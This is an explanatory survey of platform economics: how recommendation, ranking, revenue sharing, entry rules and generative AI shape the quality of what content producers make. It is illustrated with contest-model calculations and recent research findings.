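Qian and Jain (2024), in *Digital Content Creation*, study a platform that shares advertising revenue with producers and also chooses how to recommend their content. They find that the platform can gain by recommending content that isn't a viewer's ideal match, because this motivates producers to improve quality. Viewers and producers can also gain.

Viewers can gain when a platform's recommendations give quality more weight than viewers themselves do. Suppose one producer makes hiking videos and another makes cycling videos, and viewers' tastes range evenly from pure hiking (0) to pure cycling (1). A viewer's benefit from a video is its quality minus the distance between the video and their taste. Each view earns the producer 1, and quality q costs q²/2. If the platform recommends whichever video suits the viewer best, both producers choose a quality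 of 0.5. If it gives differences in quality 1.5 times as much weight, both choose 0.75, because a producer whose quality fell below its rival's would lose more viewers. In equilibrium, the two videos are equally good, so the bias doesn't change any recommendation and viewers still get the subject they prefer.

In this example the producers lose, because they split the same audience and spend more on it. In Qian and Jain's model producers can gain, but only in some cases, so a platform shouldn't assume that everyone will benefit.

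Qian and Jain also find that viewers can be worse off when they know more about the content and rely less on recommendations. This may be because the platform can't give extra weight to quality when viewers choose for themselves. In the example, quality then falls back to 0.5. But more accurate data on viewers' tastes can benefit all three sides.

### Selling the top slot

Money can also flow from producers to the platform. On RedNote and TikTok, producers can pay to promote their own content. In *Navigating the Creator Economy*, Ren (2025) models a platform that divides views between quality and paid promotion. Giving promotion more weight doesn't necessarily make producers spend more on it, and quality can rise or fall. Ren recommends offering promotion only when good content is cheap enough to make and the number of producers is moderate. Ren also advises against combining promotion with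 revenue sharing, a combination YouTube uses. Competing platforms may give promotion more weight than a monopoly would, and quality may be lower.

Kraemer and Zierke (2020), in *Paying for Prominence*, compare selling the top position with awarding it for quality. Two producers offer free content, such as apps, and share the revenue from its use with the platform. Under organic ranking, the platform tries to put the better item on top but sometimes gets the order wrong. Under sponsored ranking, it auctions the top position, and the winner pays the loser's bid.

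Organic ranking should produce better content because producers have to compete on quality, but two forces favor an auction. When the platform takes a larger share of revenue, producers bid less, so a platform that runs an auction takes a smaller share, which leaves producers with more reason to invest. An auction also avoids mistakes in measuring quality. The top position brings more extra users to a better item, so the better producer bids more and always wins.

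Kraemer and Zierke's formulas give these qualities when an item gets 6 users per unit of quality in the top position and 4 in the second.

| Case | Organic: stronger, weaker producer | Sponsored: stronger, weaker producer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal costs, no ranking mistakes | 1.96, 1.96 | 1.77, 1.18 |
| Stronger producer has a quarter of the costs, no mistakes | 6.00, 1.00 | 6.32, 1.05 |
| Same costs as the row above, ranking correct 75% of the time | 5.50, 1.13 | 6.32, 1.05 |

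Organic ranking clearly does better when the producers are equal and the platform measures quality well. In the sponsored column of that row, one of the two identical producers invests more and wins the auction, while the other takes second place. When one producer is far ahead, there is no competition on quality for the auction to reduce, and the auction does slightly better because the platform takes 47% of revenue instead of 50%. Ranking mistakes then widen the gap for the stronger producer, but they help the weaker one, who sometimes gets the top position by accident.

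Search engines and app stores often weigh both bids and quality, so a better item needs a smaller bid to win. Kraemer and Zierke find that this discount gives the winner an extra reason to invest, but that no weighting is best in every case. They also find that a platform that always gives the top position to its own product discourages the rival but improves its own product, sometimes by enough to benefit consumers.

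The case for auctions depends on good content gaining more from the top position than bad content does. That is plausible for games, since a good game keeps people playing for months. It is much less plausible where clickbait or scams compete, because they may earn more from the top position than honest content does and so win the auction.

The comparison also assumes that the platform makes its organic ranking as good as it can. Janssen, Jungbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Search Platforms*, find that a platform that sells positions instead puts the products it considers best in the sponsored ones. It also makes the organic results less informative, as far as consumers will tolerate. Both choices raise its income from auctions and commissions.

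### Where producers' income comes from

Most of producers' income doesn't come from platforms. EMARKETER's *FAQ on the creator economy* (2026) forecasts that US-based social media creators will earn $20.6 billion in 2026. Sponsored content accounts for 59% of that (about $12 billion) and platform payouts, which include shared advertising revenue and creator funds, for 24.4% (about $5 billion). Another 8.2% comes from affiliate marketing, where producers earn commission on products sold through their links. These are shares of total earnings, so they mostly describe the producers who earn a lot. Someone with a few hundred followers probably has no sponsor and may be posting for fun.

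Sponsors generally pay for an audience, so much of the reward comes with the slot, whatever the platform does with its own cash. If the platform controls about a quarter of the reward and shares it among the four best producers, average quality in the five-video example falls between 0.333 and 0.398, the last two rows of the cash table. To get close to the 0.437 of all-but-last, the platform would have to show viewers weaker videos.

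Sponsorship also makes exposure a cheap reward for the platform, because sponsors pay producers for their audience. In Chen and colleagues' model, this raises π′(X) and delays the switch to cash. A view today may also bring a producer income for years if the viewer becomes a follower. *Dynamic Traffic Allocation for Revenue Maximization on Creator Economy Platform* (2026) therefore models traffic as earning money both directly, through advertising, and indirectly, through the followers it brings.

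## What happens when producers multiply or production gets cheaper?

Most of the examples so far had five producers, and a video of a given quality always cost the same to make. On a real platform, anyone with a phone can join, and software, most recently generative AI, keeps making production cheaper.

### More producers for the same slot

Under winner-take-all with β = 2, both measures of quality fall as producers multiply, but at very different speeds.

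| Producers | Average quality | Quality shown | Videos above 0.5, on average | Chance that even the best is below 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 1.50 | 6% |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 1.46 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.669 | 1.39 | 25% |

Average quality falls sharply as the number of producers grows because their total spending stays at 1, so a hundred producers spend 0.01 each on average. Even if they all spent exactly that, average quality would be only 0.1, and under winner-take-all most spend far less.

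Quality shown stays high as producers multiply because a few producers still do most of the spending. On average, the winner spends two-thirds of the slot's value when two producers compete and half when 100 do. The number of good videos hardly changes, so the extra producers mostly add videos that nobody sees. Viewers lose a little because each producer gambles on a good video less often when it has more rivals, and sometimes nobody does. However, quality shown never falls below two-thirds.

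The all-but-last policy has no such limit, so a platform that expects many producers has a stronger reason to concentrate exposure than a platform with five producers.

These results assume a fixed audience. Ghosh and Hummel found that even the lowest quality in equilibrium approaches the best possible as the audience grows without limit. In the one-slot game, multiplying the slot's value by V multiplies every quality by V^(1/β). At β = 2, the slot would have to be worth about 280 times as much to bring average quality among 100 producers back to 0.333.

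### Can a newcomer make a profit?

Suppose a sixth producer with the same costs joins the five under winner-take-all, and the five don't change their strategies. An incumbent's video of quality 0.5 beats its four rivals with probability 0.25, which equals its cost. The newcomer has to beat five rivals, so its video of the same quality wins with probability 0.177, and it loses 0.073 on average. The newcomer loses on average at every quality between 0 and 1, because a video of quality q costs q² but wins with probability q^2.5.

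Zhu and colleagues prove this for any cost function under which a perfect item costs more than 1, and for any policy that raises no prize when a producer joins and that gives the new last rank nothing. One such policy always splits exposure among the top three.

All-but-last doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because a sixth producer turns fifth place from a losing rank into a winning one. The newcomer still loses money, though, because the extra prize doesn't make up for each prize being smaller. A newcomer whose video sits at quantile x of the incumbents' distribution earns (1 - (1-x)^5)/5, and the video costs (1 - (1-x)^4)/4, which is larger for every x above 0. At the median, the newcomer earns 0.194 and spends 0.234.

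This barrier keeps out only newcomers who are no more efficient than the incumbents, and only if the incumbents ignore them. If the incumbents adjust, all six producers earn zero, as the five did before. The barrier also doesn't keep out worthless uploads, because a newcomer who spends nothing loses nothing. A producer whose costs are 5% lower can still enter, make a video of quality 1 for 0.95, beat every incumbent for certain and keep 0.05.

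Uploading even a poor video also usually has a cost. Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, argue that a model should include this cost because people can avoid it by staying away, and many sites have too few contributors. In the one-slot game, a producer who uploads the poorest possible video wins only if nobody else uploads. In equilibrium, the chance that nobody else uploads must equal the cost of uploading as a fraction of the slot's value. If that fraction is a tenth, only 2.3 out of 100 potential producers upload on average, and the quality shown is 0.57. If it is a hundredth, 4.5 upload on average and the quality shown is 0.66. A lower cost therefore brings more uploads and, at least in this game, slightly higher quality.

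### Charging producers to enter

A platform can't always choose its own prizes, because some of the reward comes from advertisers and sponsors. In that case, Zhu and colleagues suggest charging every producer the same entry fee and adding the money to the prizes. No rank may receive less than before, and the last-ranked producer must at least get its fee back.

In one example, three producers have linear costs, and the top two share the reward equally. The platform charges each producer 0.5, then refunds the fees but gives the second-place producer's refund to the winner. The winner's net prize is now 1 and the other two net nothing, so the contest is winner-take-all. The expected quality of the best item rises from 0.45 to 0.6.

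The best use of the fees depends on the platform's goal. If costs are convex and the platform wants high average quality, it should use the money to raise the lowest prizes, which moves the contest towards all-but-last. If it wants the best possible top item, it should give the winner everything left over after refunding the last rank. (Zhu and colleagues prove this second part under the condition on costs that they also need for winner-take-all.)

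The fees have to be large. With five producers and a slot worth 1, the platform must charge each producer 0.75 to turn winner-take-all into all-but-last, and 0.25 to do the reverse. The fee moves prizes between ranks, and because even the last-ranked producer gets it back, it deters only those who can't raise the cash.

Under proportional sharing, where each producer gets exposure in proportion to its share of total quality, a fee keeps out the weakest producers because they earn too little to cover it. Zhu and colleagues simulated 30 producers with different costs and found that any fee lowered the total quality of the catalogue. On measures that put more weight on the best items, a moderate fee raised the score but a high one lowered it.

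### Testing entries and limiting their number

A platform can let everybody in and test what they make instead of charging producers. In *Incentivizing high-quality user-generated content*, Ghosh and McAfee (2011) treat quality as the probability that a viewer likes an item. Their rule shows each new item to a fixed number of viewers, removes it if any of them dislikes it, and divides the rest of the audience equally among the items that remain.

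An invented example shows why this works. Suppose an item of quality q costs a producer the value of 1,000/(1-q) views, so the worst item costs the value of 1,000 views and the cost grows without limit as q approaches 1. With A test viewers, an item of quality q survives with probability q^A. The return per unit of cost is then highest at q = A/(A+1), and new producers keep joining until that return just covers the cost.

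With 10 test viewers, quality is 0.91, each item costs as much to produce as 11,000 views are worth, and an audience of 1.1 million views supports 100 producers. With 100 test viewers, quality rises to 0.99, but supporting 100 producers takes about 10 million views. As its audience grows, the platform can therefore add test viewers slowly enough that both quality and the number of producers rise, as Ghosh and McAfee show.

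The rule is wasteful, though, because with 10 test viewers it removes six out of ten of the items that 91% of viewers would like. Producers can also exploit it with content that costs nothing to make. A survivor in this example gets about 28,500 views, so a free item that 60% of viewers like still gets about 170 views on average, and its producer can upload thousands more. The platform would need many more test viewers to make that pointless.

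A platform could also limit the number of competitors directly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction*, study an organiser who knows everyone's ability, admits only the most able and divides a fixed budget among them by rank. They conclude that admitting two contestants and giving the whole budget to the winner maximises the highest individual effort, because each extra contestant lowers the others' chances and so their effort. To maximise total effort when costs are linear, they recommend a longer shortlist, of at most about 32% of a large field, with equal prizes for everyone on it except the last.

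But the gains they calculate can't be right. They find that a shortlist of two multiplies the highest effort by a factor that grows without limit, with the logarithm of the number of applicants. Because abilities in their model are bounded and the prize is fixed, with enough applicants the strongest contestant would be exerting more effort than the prize is worth and would do better to exert none. Their figure for total effort, which grows in proportion to the number of applicants, is wrong for the same reason.

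The advice has better support in the equal-producer game, where quality shown is highest with two producers. Cutting the field from 100 producers to two raises quality shown only modestly, by a fifth at β = 2 and by a third when costs are linear. The platform would also have to choose the two based on their past work, which would exclude producers without a record.

### Cheaper production for everyone

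Suppose an item of quality q now costs γq^β, where γ (gamma) sets the general level of costs. The equal-profit condition becomes γq^β = h(x), so every quality in the equilibrium is multiplied by γ^(-1/β). Halving costs doubles quality at β = 1, raises it by 41% at β = 2, and raises it by 19% at β = 4. Quality rises by the same proportion under every exposure policy, so cheaper production doesn't change which policy is best. Producers gain nothing, because competition still makes them collectively spend the slot's full value, and the entire saving goes into quality.

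This calculation assumes that costs fall by the same proportion for every producer and at every quality. If only one producer gets the better tool, the others may give up and viewers may see worse content, as in the contests between unequal producers. The calculation also ignores that quality may have a ceiling. Perhaps most importantly, it leaves out the possibility that a new tool makes ordinary work nearly free but does little for excellent work.

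Suppose all five producers can get an item of some fixed quality for free, while anything better still costs q². Under winner-take-all, a producer who uploads the free item wins only if all the others do the same and the platform picks that producer in a random tie-break. If the free quality is 0.5, each producer uploads the free item about three-quarters of the time in equilibrium and has an expected profit of 0.0625. A producer who makes an item slightly better than 0.5 wins with probability 0.3125 at a cost of 0.25, which gives the same expected profit.

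| Free quality | Producers who upload it unchanged | Average quality | Quality shown | Total spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.333 | 0.714 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.434 | 0.703 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.557 | 0.707 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 88% | 0.713 | 0.758 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 |

A free tool that makes mediocre videos improves the catalogue but makes what viewers see slightly worse. Producers can fall back on the tool's videos, which sometimes win the top slot, so fewer producers attempt anything ambitious, and the tool's videos are too poor to make up for the loss. Viewers gain only when the tool's videos can compete with the better handmade ones. Any free tool also leaves producers with a profit, because together they no longer spend the slot's full value competing for it.

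### How much of the supply is AI-made?

Some of the clearest counts of AI-generated content come from music, because the streaming service Deezer runs a detector on uploads. In July 2026, Deezer was receiving 90,000 AI-generated songs a day, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). Belfiore's *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (2026) reports that these songs passed half of all daily uploads for the first time that month but had little effect on what people stream. By 13 October, Deezer had detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks and excluded them from its recommendations, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

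People keep uploading these tracks even though the tracks have no chance of getting the recommended slot, partly because each one costs them almost nothing. They probably also upload for rewards that the one-slot game leaves out. For example, someone who uses fake listeners to collect royalties doesn't need a recommendation. Belfiore reports that Deezer plans to remove tracks linked to fraud, as well as tracks that nobody has played for months.

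### When AI makes too much of the same thing

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models an oversupply that isn't caused by poor quality. Viewers prefer different versions of a thing, such as different breeds of dog in a picture. Creators can make their own favourite version by hand, at a cost, or get a random version from an AI for free. Each item earns less when the platform already has many similar ones.

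Suppose viewers split evenly between two versions, but 90% of the AI's pictures are of the first. Suppose also that a handmade picture costs as much as it would earn on a balanced platform, and that earnings per picture fall with the square root of crowding. Chaimanowong's formulas then imply that 95% of creators use the AI. The half of the audience who want the second version get 14% of the pictures, and the platform earns 8% less than it would with a balanced catalogue. If more than about 14% of the AI's pictures were of the second version, nobody would make pictures by hand.

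Chaimanowong's "AI-slop" result is that the catalogue can't match viewers' tastes exactly unless the AI's output does, whatever bonus the platform pays to items above a revenue threshold. But such a bonus can bring the catalogue as close to those tastes as the platform likes. Undersupplied versions earn more per item, so the platform can use the threshold to reward them without an AI detector.

Larger bonuses always raise the platform's revenue in this model, but they may not raise its profit. In the example with two versions, the bonuses cost more than they bring in unless the platform keeps nearly two-thirds of the revenue, and Chaimanowong puts typical commissions at 30% to 45%. The result depends on the assumption that creators can't steer the free AI. If they could ask for the scarce version at no cost, they would, and the gap would close.

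### Making producers label AI content

Deezer tags AI-generated music itself, but other platforms ask creators to disclose it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) compares a platform that relies on its own imperfect detector with one that also requires creators to disclose AI use and penalises those it catches hiding it. Viewers in the model value AI content less when it is labelled, and the loss ranges from almost none of its value to all of it, depending on the subject.

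In their illustrations, Wu and colleagues use a detector that is right 60% of the time, a commission of 30% and handmade content that costs half of the revenue it brings in. This example keeps those values and assumes that AI content is just as good as handmade content and costs half as much.

| | Detector only | Disclosure required, nobody hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creators who use AI | 60% | 36% |
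| Platform's revenue | 0.268 | 0.281 |
| Creators' total profit | 0.274 | 0.245 |

Without the disclosure rule, many creators use AI in subjects where viewers dislike it, because it saves them money and they have a 40% chance of avoiding the label. The platform bears part of the loss in engagement and gets none of the savings. Disclosure removes most of that AI content and cuts creators' profit by 11%.

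If AI content is 1.5 times as good as handmade content, the platform does better without a rule requiring creators to disclose AI use, because the rule would discourage them from making valuable content. If the AI is poor or saves little, few creators use it where viewers object, and the rule again does more harm than good. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both intermediate. They also find that creators as a group always lose from the requirement.

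All this depends on viewers valuing content less because it is labelled. Deezer (2026) published a survey that measures something slightly different, the demand for labels. It found that 80% of people want all AI music labelled and that 72% of streaming users want to know when their platform recommends a fully AI-generated track. But 74% of streaming users thought they had no such music in their playlists, while Deezer's own data showed that 57% did have some. People who chose those songs without knowing their origin seem to like them well enough, and the model's results depend on how many would drop them after seeing a label.

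### When the AI learns from the producers

A platform's own AI can also compete with the producers whose work trained it. In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025), each creator chooses how good to make their content and whether to let the platform's AI train on it. Viewers divide their attention among the creators and the AI in proportion to quality. The platform pays a fraction of the AI's earnings to the creators who shared their work.

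A creator shares when that fraction exceeds the creator's weight in the total quality on the platform, including the AI's. Suppose three creators have qualities of 2, 1 and 1, and the platform pays out 45% of the AI's earnings. The large creator makes up half of the total and refuses at first. The two small ones make up a quarter each, so they share. If the AI's quality is half the total quality it trains on, it now has a quality of 1. The large creator's weight falls to 40%, which is below 45%, so the large creator shares too. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this cascade to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everybody worse off.

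In a large market, a small payout is enough to make everyone share, but a smaller payout gives creators less reason to invest in quality. In simulations with 20 creators, a stronger AI lowered the total quality of human work unless the platform passed on nearly all of the AI's earnings.

These results depend on the AI being worthless without the creators' consent. If it has already learned from the rest of the internet, withholding one channel's videos hardly weakens it, and the bargaining power that creators have in the model disappears. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) reaches a more reassuring result by also assuming that the AI depends on human work. When human work in each subject makes the AI more productive in the others, a platform that buys content keeps paying humans in every subject, and in some subjects it buys more than its viewers need.

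AI tools can also pass the benefit of one producer's work to others. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Content Creation with Spillovers*, assume that other people's effort improves everyone's content and never makes a creator's own effort less productive. They show that winner-take-all and proportional sharing can then both lack an equilibrium in which each creator settles on a fixed effort. Winner-take-all has no such equilibrium even without spillovers, so the result matters more for proportional sharing, which does have one without spillovers when costs are convex.

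The proposed remedy is to stop ranking creators against each other. The platform promises each creator a fixed maximum share of attention and delivers it in proportion to that creator's own quality. A rival's better video then takes no attention from a creator and may help them. The platform has to withhold attention from weak work, and finding the best set of shares is computationally hard in general. The scheme also gives up the main advantage of winner-take-all, which is that viewers always get the best item.

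### When AI answers take the clicks

Search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links, which shrinks the prize for the people who write the pages. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* with 50 people on a mock search engine. Each person did eight searches with ordinary results, eight with an AI answer on top and eight with an AI answer that cited four of the pages. They used the clicks to estimate the chance that a user looks at each result.

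| | Ordinary results | AI answer | AI answer with citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of looking at the top result | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Expected number of pages looked at | 4.66 | 3.10 | 3.82 |

The last row includes looks at pages cited inside the answer. Everyone saw the three designs in the same order, so tiredness or practice may account for some of the drop.

The cost-scaling rule gives a rough estimate of how this affects quality. In the one-slot game, losing a third of the prize lowers every quality by 18% at β = 2. Quality falls more on search pages, because in Wu and colleagues' model a page earns its position's attention multiplied by its own quality. Cutting every position's attention by a third then lowers quality by a third at β = 2. An AI tool that also halved writing costs would more than offset this loss, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

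Wu and colleagues put the measured figures into their model and let page writers adjust their effort. In the short run, a good enough AI answer could raise the search engine's profit. Once the writers had cut their effort, profit was lower than without AI answers in every setting they tried. This happens because the model assumes writers earn only from clicks, so they put in less effort when fewer people look at their pages. The AI answer also gets worse, because its quality in the model rises and falls with the average quality of the pages. The loss was smaller when the AI could make a better answer out of the same pages.

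Citations and payments to writers raised long-run profit in every setting, and in most settings raised it above its level without AI answers. For equally able writers, the best payment rate per unit of quality is the same for every rank except the last. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing citations so that every page but the last gains the same amount of attention. These measures helped least when the search engine earned little per view, or when good pages were so cheap to write that people wrote them anyway.

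## What if the platform cannot measure quality exactly?

In the rank contest, the platform always puts the better item first. Real platforms estimate quality from clicks, watch time and ratings, and those estimates can fail in three ways. They can contain random errors, so a worse video sometimes outranks a better one. They can be late, because the platform has to learn how good a producer is from past viewers. And they can measure something other than what viewers value, such as how tempting a thumbnail looks.

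### Noisy rankings

Suppose five producers with β = 2 have all made videos of quality 0.4. Under an exact winner-take-all ranking, a producer who raises quality to 0.41 wins the whole slot. Under proportional sharing, where exposure follows each producer's share of total quality, the same increase raises the producer's exposure only from 0.200 to 0.204 but adds 0.008 to its cost, so the producer loses money.

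Economists call this a Tullock contest. Zhu and colleagues restate a 1997 theorem by Szidarovszky and Okuguchi that, with convex costs, proportional sharing has exactly one equilibrium with fixed qualities, even when producers' costs differ. With equal producers it is easy to find. A producer whose rivals' qualities add up to R earns q/(q+R) - q^β, and the best choice of q satisfies R/(q+R)² = βq^(β-1). If everyone makes the same choice, R = (n-1)q, which gives

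q^β = (n-1)/(n²β).

With five producers and β = 2, each spends 0.08 on a video of quality 0.283, gets a fifth of the exposure and makes a profit of 0.12.

| | Winner-take-all | All-but-last | Proportional sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average quality | 0.333 | 0.437 | 0.283 |
| Quality shown | 0.714 | 0.468 | 0.283 |
| Total spending | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Profit each | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The slot is still worth 1 and the producers still receive all of it, but together they spend only 0.4 on quality and keep 0.6 as profit. At the equilibrium, 1% more quality raises a producer's exposure by 0.8% and its cost by 2%, so each producer stops raising quality once its cost reaches 40% of what it earns. Total spending is (n-1)/(nβ), so producers keep more when costs are steeper. The profit gives newcomers a reason to join, but more producers would hardly help viewers, because at β = 2 total spending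 never exceeds half the slot's value.

A platform can end up with proportional sharing without choosing it. Suppose it always shows the item with the highest estimated quality, but each estimate is off by a random factor. For one standard error distribution, the chance that an item of quality q is shown is proportional to q^r, where r is larger when the estimates are more precise. Proportional sharing is the case r = 1, and winner-take-all is the limit as r grows. The equilibrium formula becomes q^β = r(n-1)/(n²β), so with five producers and β = 2, q² = 0.08r.

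| r | Typical error in the estimate | Quality of every item | Profit each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | A factor of 13 | 0.200 | 0.16 |
| 1 | A factor of 3.6 | 0.283 | 0.12 |
| 2 | A factor of 1.9 | 0.400 | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | A factor of 1.7 | 0.447 | 0 |

When r is above 2.5, producers who all chose the quality in the formula would lose money, so they go back to randomising. At exactly 2.5, they spend the slot's full value in equal shares, which gives the highest average quality possible for that total spending. All-but-last gives a slightly lower average even with perfect measurement, so a platform that cared only about average quality could prefer a somewhat inaccurate ranking. But viewers would get a quality of 0.447, compared with 0.714 under winner-take-all with perfect measurement. Under winner-take-all, randomness helps viewers only when producers choose it by gambling on risky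 ideas.

Noise also weakens the discouragement effect. When A's cost per unit of quality falls from 2 to 1 and B's stays at 2, the quality shown under winner-take-all falls from 0.333 to 0.292. Under proportional sharing, B cuts its quality only from 0.125 to 0.111 while A raises its own to 0.222, and the quality shown rises from 0.125 to 0.185. Viewers still see lower quality under proportional sharing than under winner-take-all, both before and after A's cost falls.

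### Recommenders that learn from past viewers

A platform usually has to decide whether to show a new video before it knows how good the video is, so it relies on the producer's record. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2026) studies how this affects quality. In its model, every producer makes a new item each period, a viewer arrives, and the platform picks a producer using only reactions to earlier items. The chosen producer earns 1, and every producer, chosen or not, spends q^β to make an item of quality q. Producers value a reward one period later at only a fraction δ (delta) of the same reward today.

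The platform uses a standard learning algorithm, LinHedge. It adds up how good each producer's past items were for this kind of viewer, multiplies the total by a learning rate η (eta), and recommends producers with probabilities that rise exponentially with the result (a softmax). The learning rate usually shrinks roughly as 1/√t after t periods, so that the algorithm averages over a long history and no single item changes the recommendations much. If producers' content were fixed in advance, the platform would, over time, do about as well as if it had known the best producer from the start.

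Producers who can choose their quality have little reason to invest under this algorithm. Suppose a producer plans an item of quality q. Making nothing instead would save q^β and would lower its chance of a recommendation in each later period by at most ηq. The lost rewards are worth at most ηq(δ + δ² + ...) = ηqδ/(1-δ) today. The producer makes the item only if this is at least as large as the cost, so

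q ≤ (ηδ/(1-δ))^(1/(β-1)).

Hu and colleagues prove a slightly tighter version of this bound, which also allows for occasional random recommendations and a final period. With δ = 0.9, β = 2 and η = 1/√t, quality is at most 0.09 after 10,000 periods and 0.009 after a million. Steeper costs slow the decline, because low quality then costs very little to produce. With β = 4, the corresponding bounds are 0.45 and 0.21.

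Actual quality can be much lower than the bound. If five equal producers all behave alike at β = 2, an extra unit of quality raises a producer's later chances by only 0.16η per period. Quality is then about 0.07 after 100 periods and 0.007 after 10,000.

Hu and colleagues find a similar decline for LinEXP3, an algorithm that learns only from viewers' reactions to the items it showed them. Their bound for it is proportional to (n/√t)^(1/β), though they suspect that the factor n comes from their method of proof. Keeping the learning rate high isn't a simple remedy. A platform that reacts strongly to small differences in past quality comes close to ranking producers exactly, and Hu and colleagues note that there may then be no equilibrium in which all producers choose the same fixed qualities.

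### Punishing low quality

Hu and colleagues propose keeping the slow learning but permanently ceasing to recommend any producer who makes an item below a set quality q. Producers must prefer meeting this standard to being dropped. A producer who skips investing for one period saves q^β today but loses a profit of 1/n - q^β in every later period, which is worth (1/n - q^β)δ/(1-δ) today. The saving and the loss are equal when q^β = δ/n, so the platform should set its standard just below (δ/n)^(1/β).

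If there are enough periods, the only equilibrium is for every producer to meet the standard exactly until the last period, when they have nothing left to lose and produce nothing. With five producers, δ = 0.9 and β = 2, quality stays at about 0.42 instead of falling towards zero. A higher standard would backfire because producers would accept the punishment rather than meet it.

In this model, the platform can do even better by promising the whole slot to a single producer for as long as that producer meets the standard. The producer then has five times as much to lose, and the standard can rise to δ^(1/β), or about 0.95. Hu and colleagues use this idea to show that quality needn't fall as the number of producers grows. But the platform would have to know the producer's costs and patience, since no competitor would reveal that the standard was too easy.

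Permanent exclusion works poorly when measurement is noisy. If the platform wrongly judged one good item in a hundred to be below the standard, it would exclude half of the producers who always met it within 69 periods. The proofs also assume that the platform sees the quality of every item after each period, including those it didn't show. Hu and colleagues leave open whether punishment works when the platform learns only from the items it recommends.

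### Newcomers without a record

The threat of exclusion doesn't work on a newcomer, who has no audience to lose. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (Nguyen, 2025) studies producers who must invest before anyone has seen their work. Quality is the probability q that a viewer engages with the item. The platform guarantees a newcomer m test views, and if at least s of those viewers engage, the item "graduates" to a larger audience H. The producer gets a share of the revenue from each engaged viewer and may also get a one-off cash bounty if the item graduates.

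Improving the item gets the producer more engagement from the guaranteed viewers and a better chance of passing the test. How much the chance improves depends on where the bar is. With ten test views and a bar of three engaged viewers, the chances of passing are as follows.

| Quality | Chance of passing | Gain from one more percentage point of quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 1% | 0.6 points |
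| 0.22 | 39% | 3.1 points |
| 0.60 | 99% | 0.2 points |

The test motivates producers most when their quality is close to the bar, so raising the bar can weaken incentives. If the platform required seven engaged viewers out of ten, a producer at 0.22 would gain only 0.05 points from the same improvement. If the platform gives newcomers few test views and sets a bar that effort hardly helps them clear, they invest little. The platform then concludes that newcomers make poor content and tests them even less.

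Nguyen proves that guaranteed views work best when the platform gives them as early as possible. A producer's chance of passing the test depends on how many viewers engage, not on when they watch, but producers value early views more. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, ten views in the first ten periods are worth 6.5 immediate views to a producer, while ten views spread over every other period are worth only 4.6. Both schedules use the same amount of viewers' attention, but the early one gives producers a stronger incentive.

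This seems to contradict the one-slot game, in which guaranteeing exposure to the last-ranked item lowers quality, but producers earn money differently in the two models. In the one-slot game, a view pays the same however bad the item is, so producers can earn money from guaranteed views without investing in quality. In Nguyen's model, a view pays only if the viewer engages, so a good item earns more from the same number of views. Guaranteed exposure should therefore raise quality where income depends on viewers' reactions and lower it where producers are paid per view regardless of reaction.

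Nguyen also gives a formula for the bounty that would make producers invest as much as if they received all the revenue from their item. This bounty can be expensive. Suppose graduation brings an audience worth 100 immediate views, producers get 55% of revenue and the formula is applied at a quality of 0.22. The bounty is then worth about 17 engaged views. The platform would expect to pay 6.7 in bounties per newcomer and keep only 4.9 of the revenue, so the full bounty would lose money unless newcomers brought other benefits.

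### When the platform rewards clickbait

More data can reduce random error, but it doesn't help if the platform measures the wrong thing. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models producers who can raise engagement either by improving quality, which viewers enjoy, or by using clickbait or other gaming tricks, which take less investment but annoy viewers. The platform shows the most engaging item among those the viewer would accept, and producers compete for the slot as in the winner-take-all game.

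In the simplest example, an item with quality q and clickbait g gets engagement q + g and costs q + kg to produce, where k < 1 is the cost per unit of clickbait. A viewer's benefit is a + q - g/t, where a is the value of an effortless item and t is the viewer's tolerance for clickbait. Viewers reject an item if its benefit is negative.

Producers use as much clickbait as viewers will tolerate, because raising engagement takes less investment with clickbait than with quality. To add more, they must also raise quality so that viewers still accept the item. Among items made for identical viewers, one with more clickbait therefore never has lower quality.

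With two producers, a = 1 and t = 1, the equilibrium formulas give these results.

| How the platform recommends | Quality of the item watched | Viewer's benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By engagement, clickbait free (k = 0) | 0.667 | 0 |
| By engagement, k = 0.1 | 0.515 | 0.003 |
| By engagement, k = 0.5 | 0.139 | 0.083 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.667 | 1.667 |

Random recommendation gives producers no reason to invest in quality or clickbait, so viewers get effortless items worth 1 to them. Engagement ranking leads producers to improve their items but also to add clickbait until almost all of the benefit is gone. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, when viewers are identical, engagement ranking is always worse for them than random recommendation if effortless items have some value (a above 0). If effortless items have no value, viewers get zero benefit under both policies.

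Engagement ranking can beat random recommendation when viewers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, because an item kept acceptable to a less tolerant viewer gives a more tolerant one some benefit. Immorlica and colleagues found cases where engagement ranking did better with two fairly similar types of viewer, and cases where it did worse with two types that were far apart. With many very different types, each producer aims at one small group and has little to gain from investing in quality. Immorlica and colleagues also show that ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.

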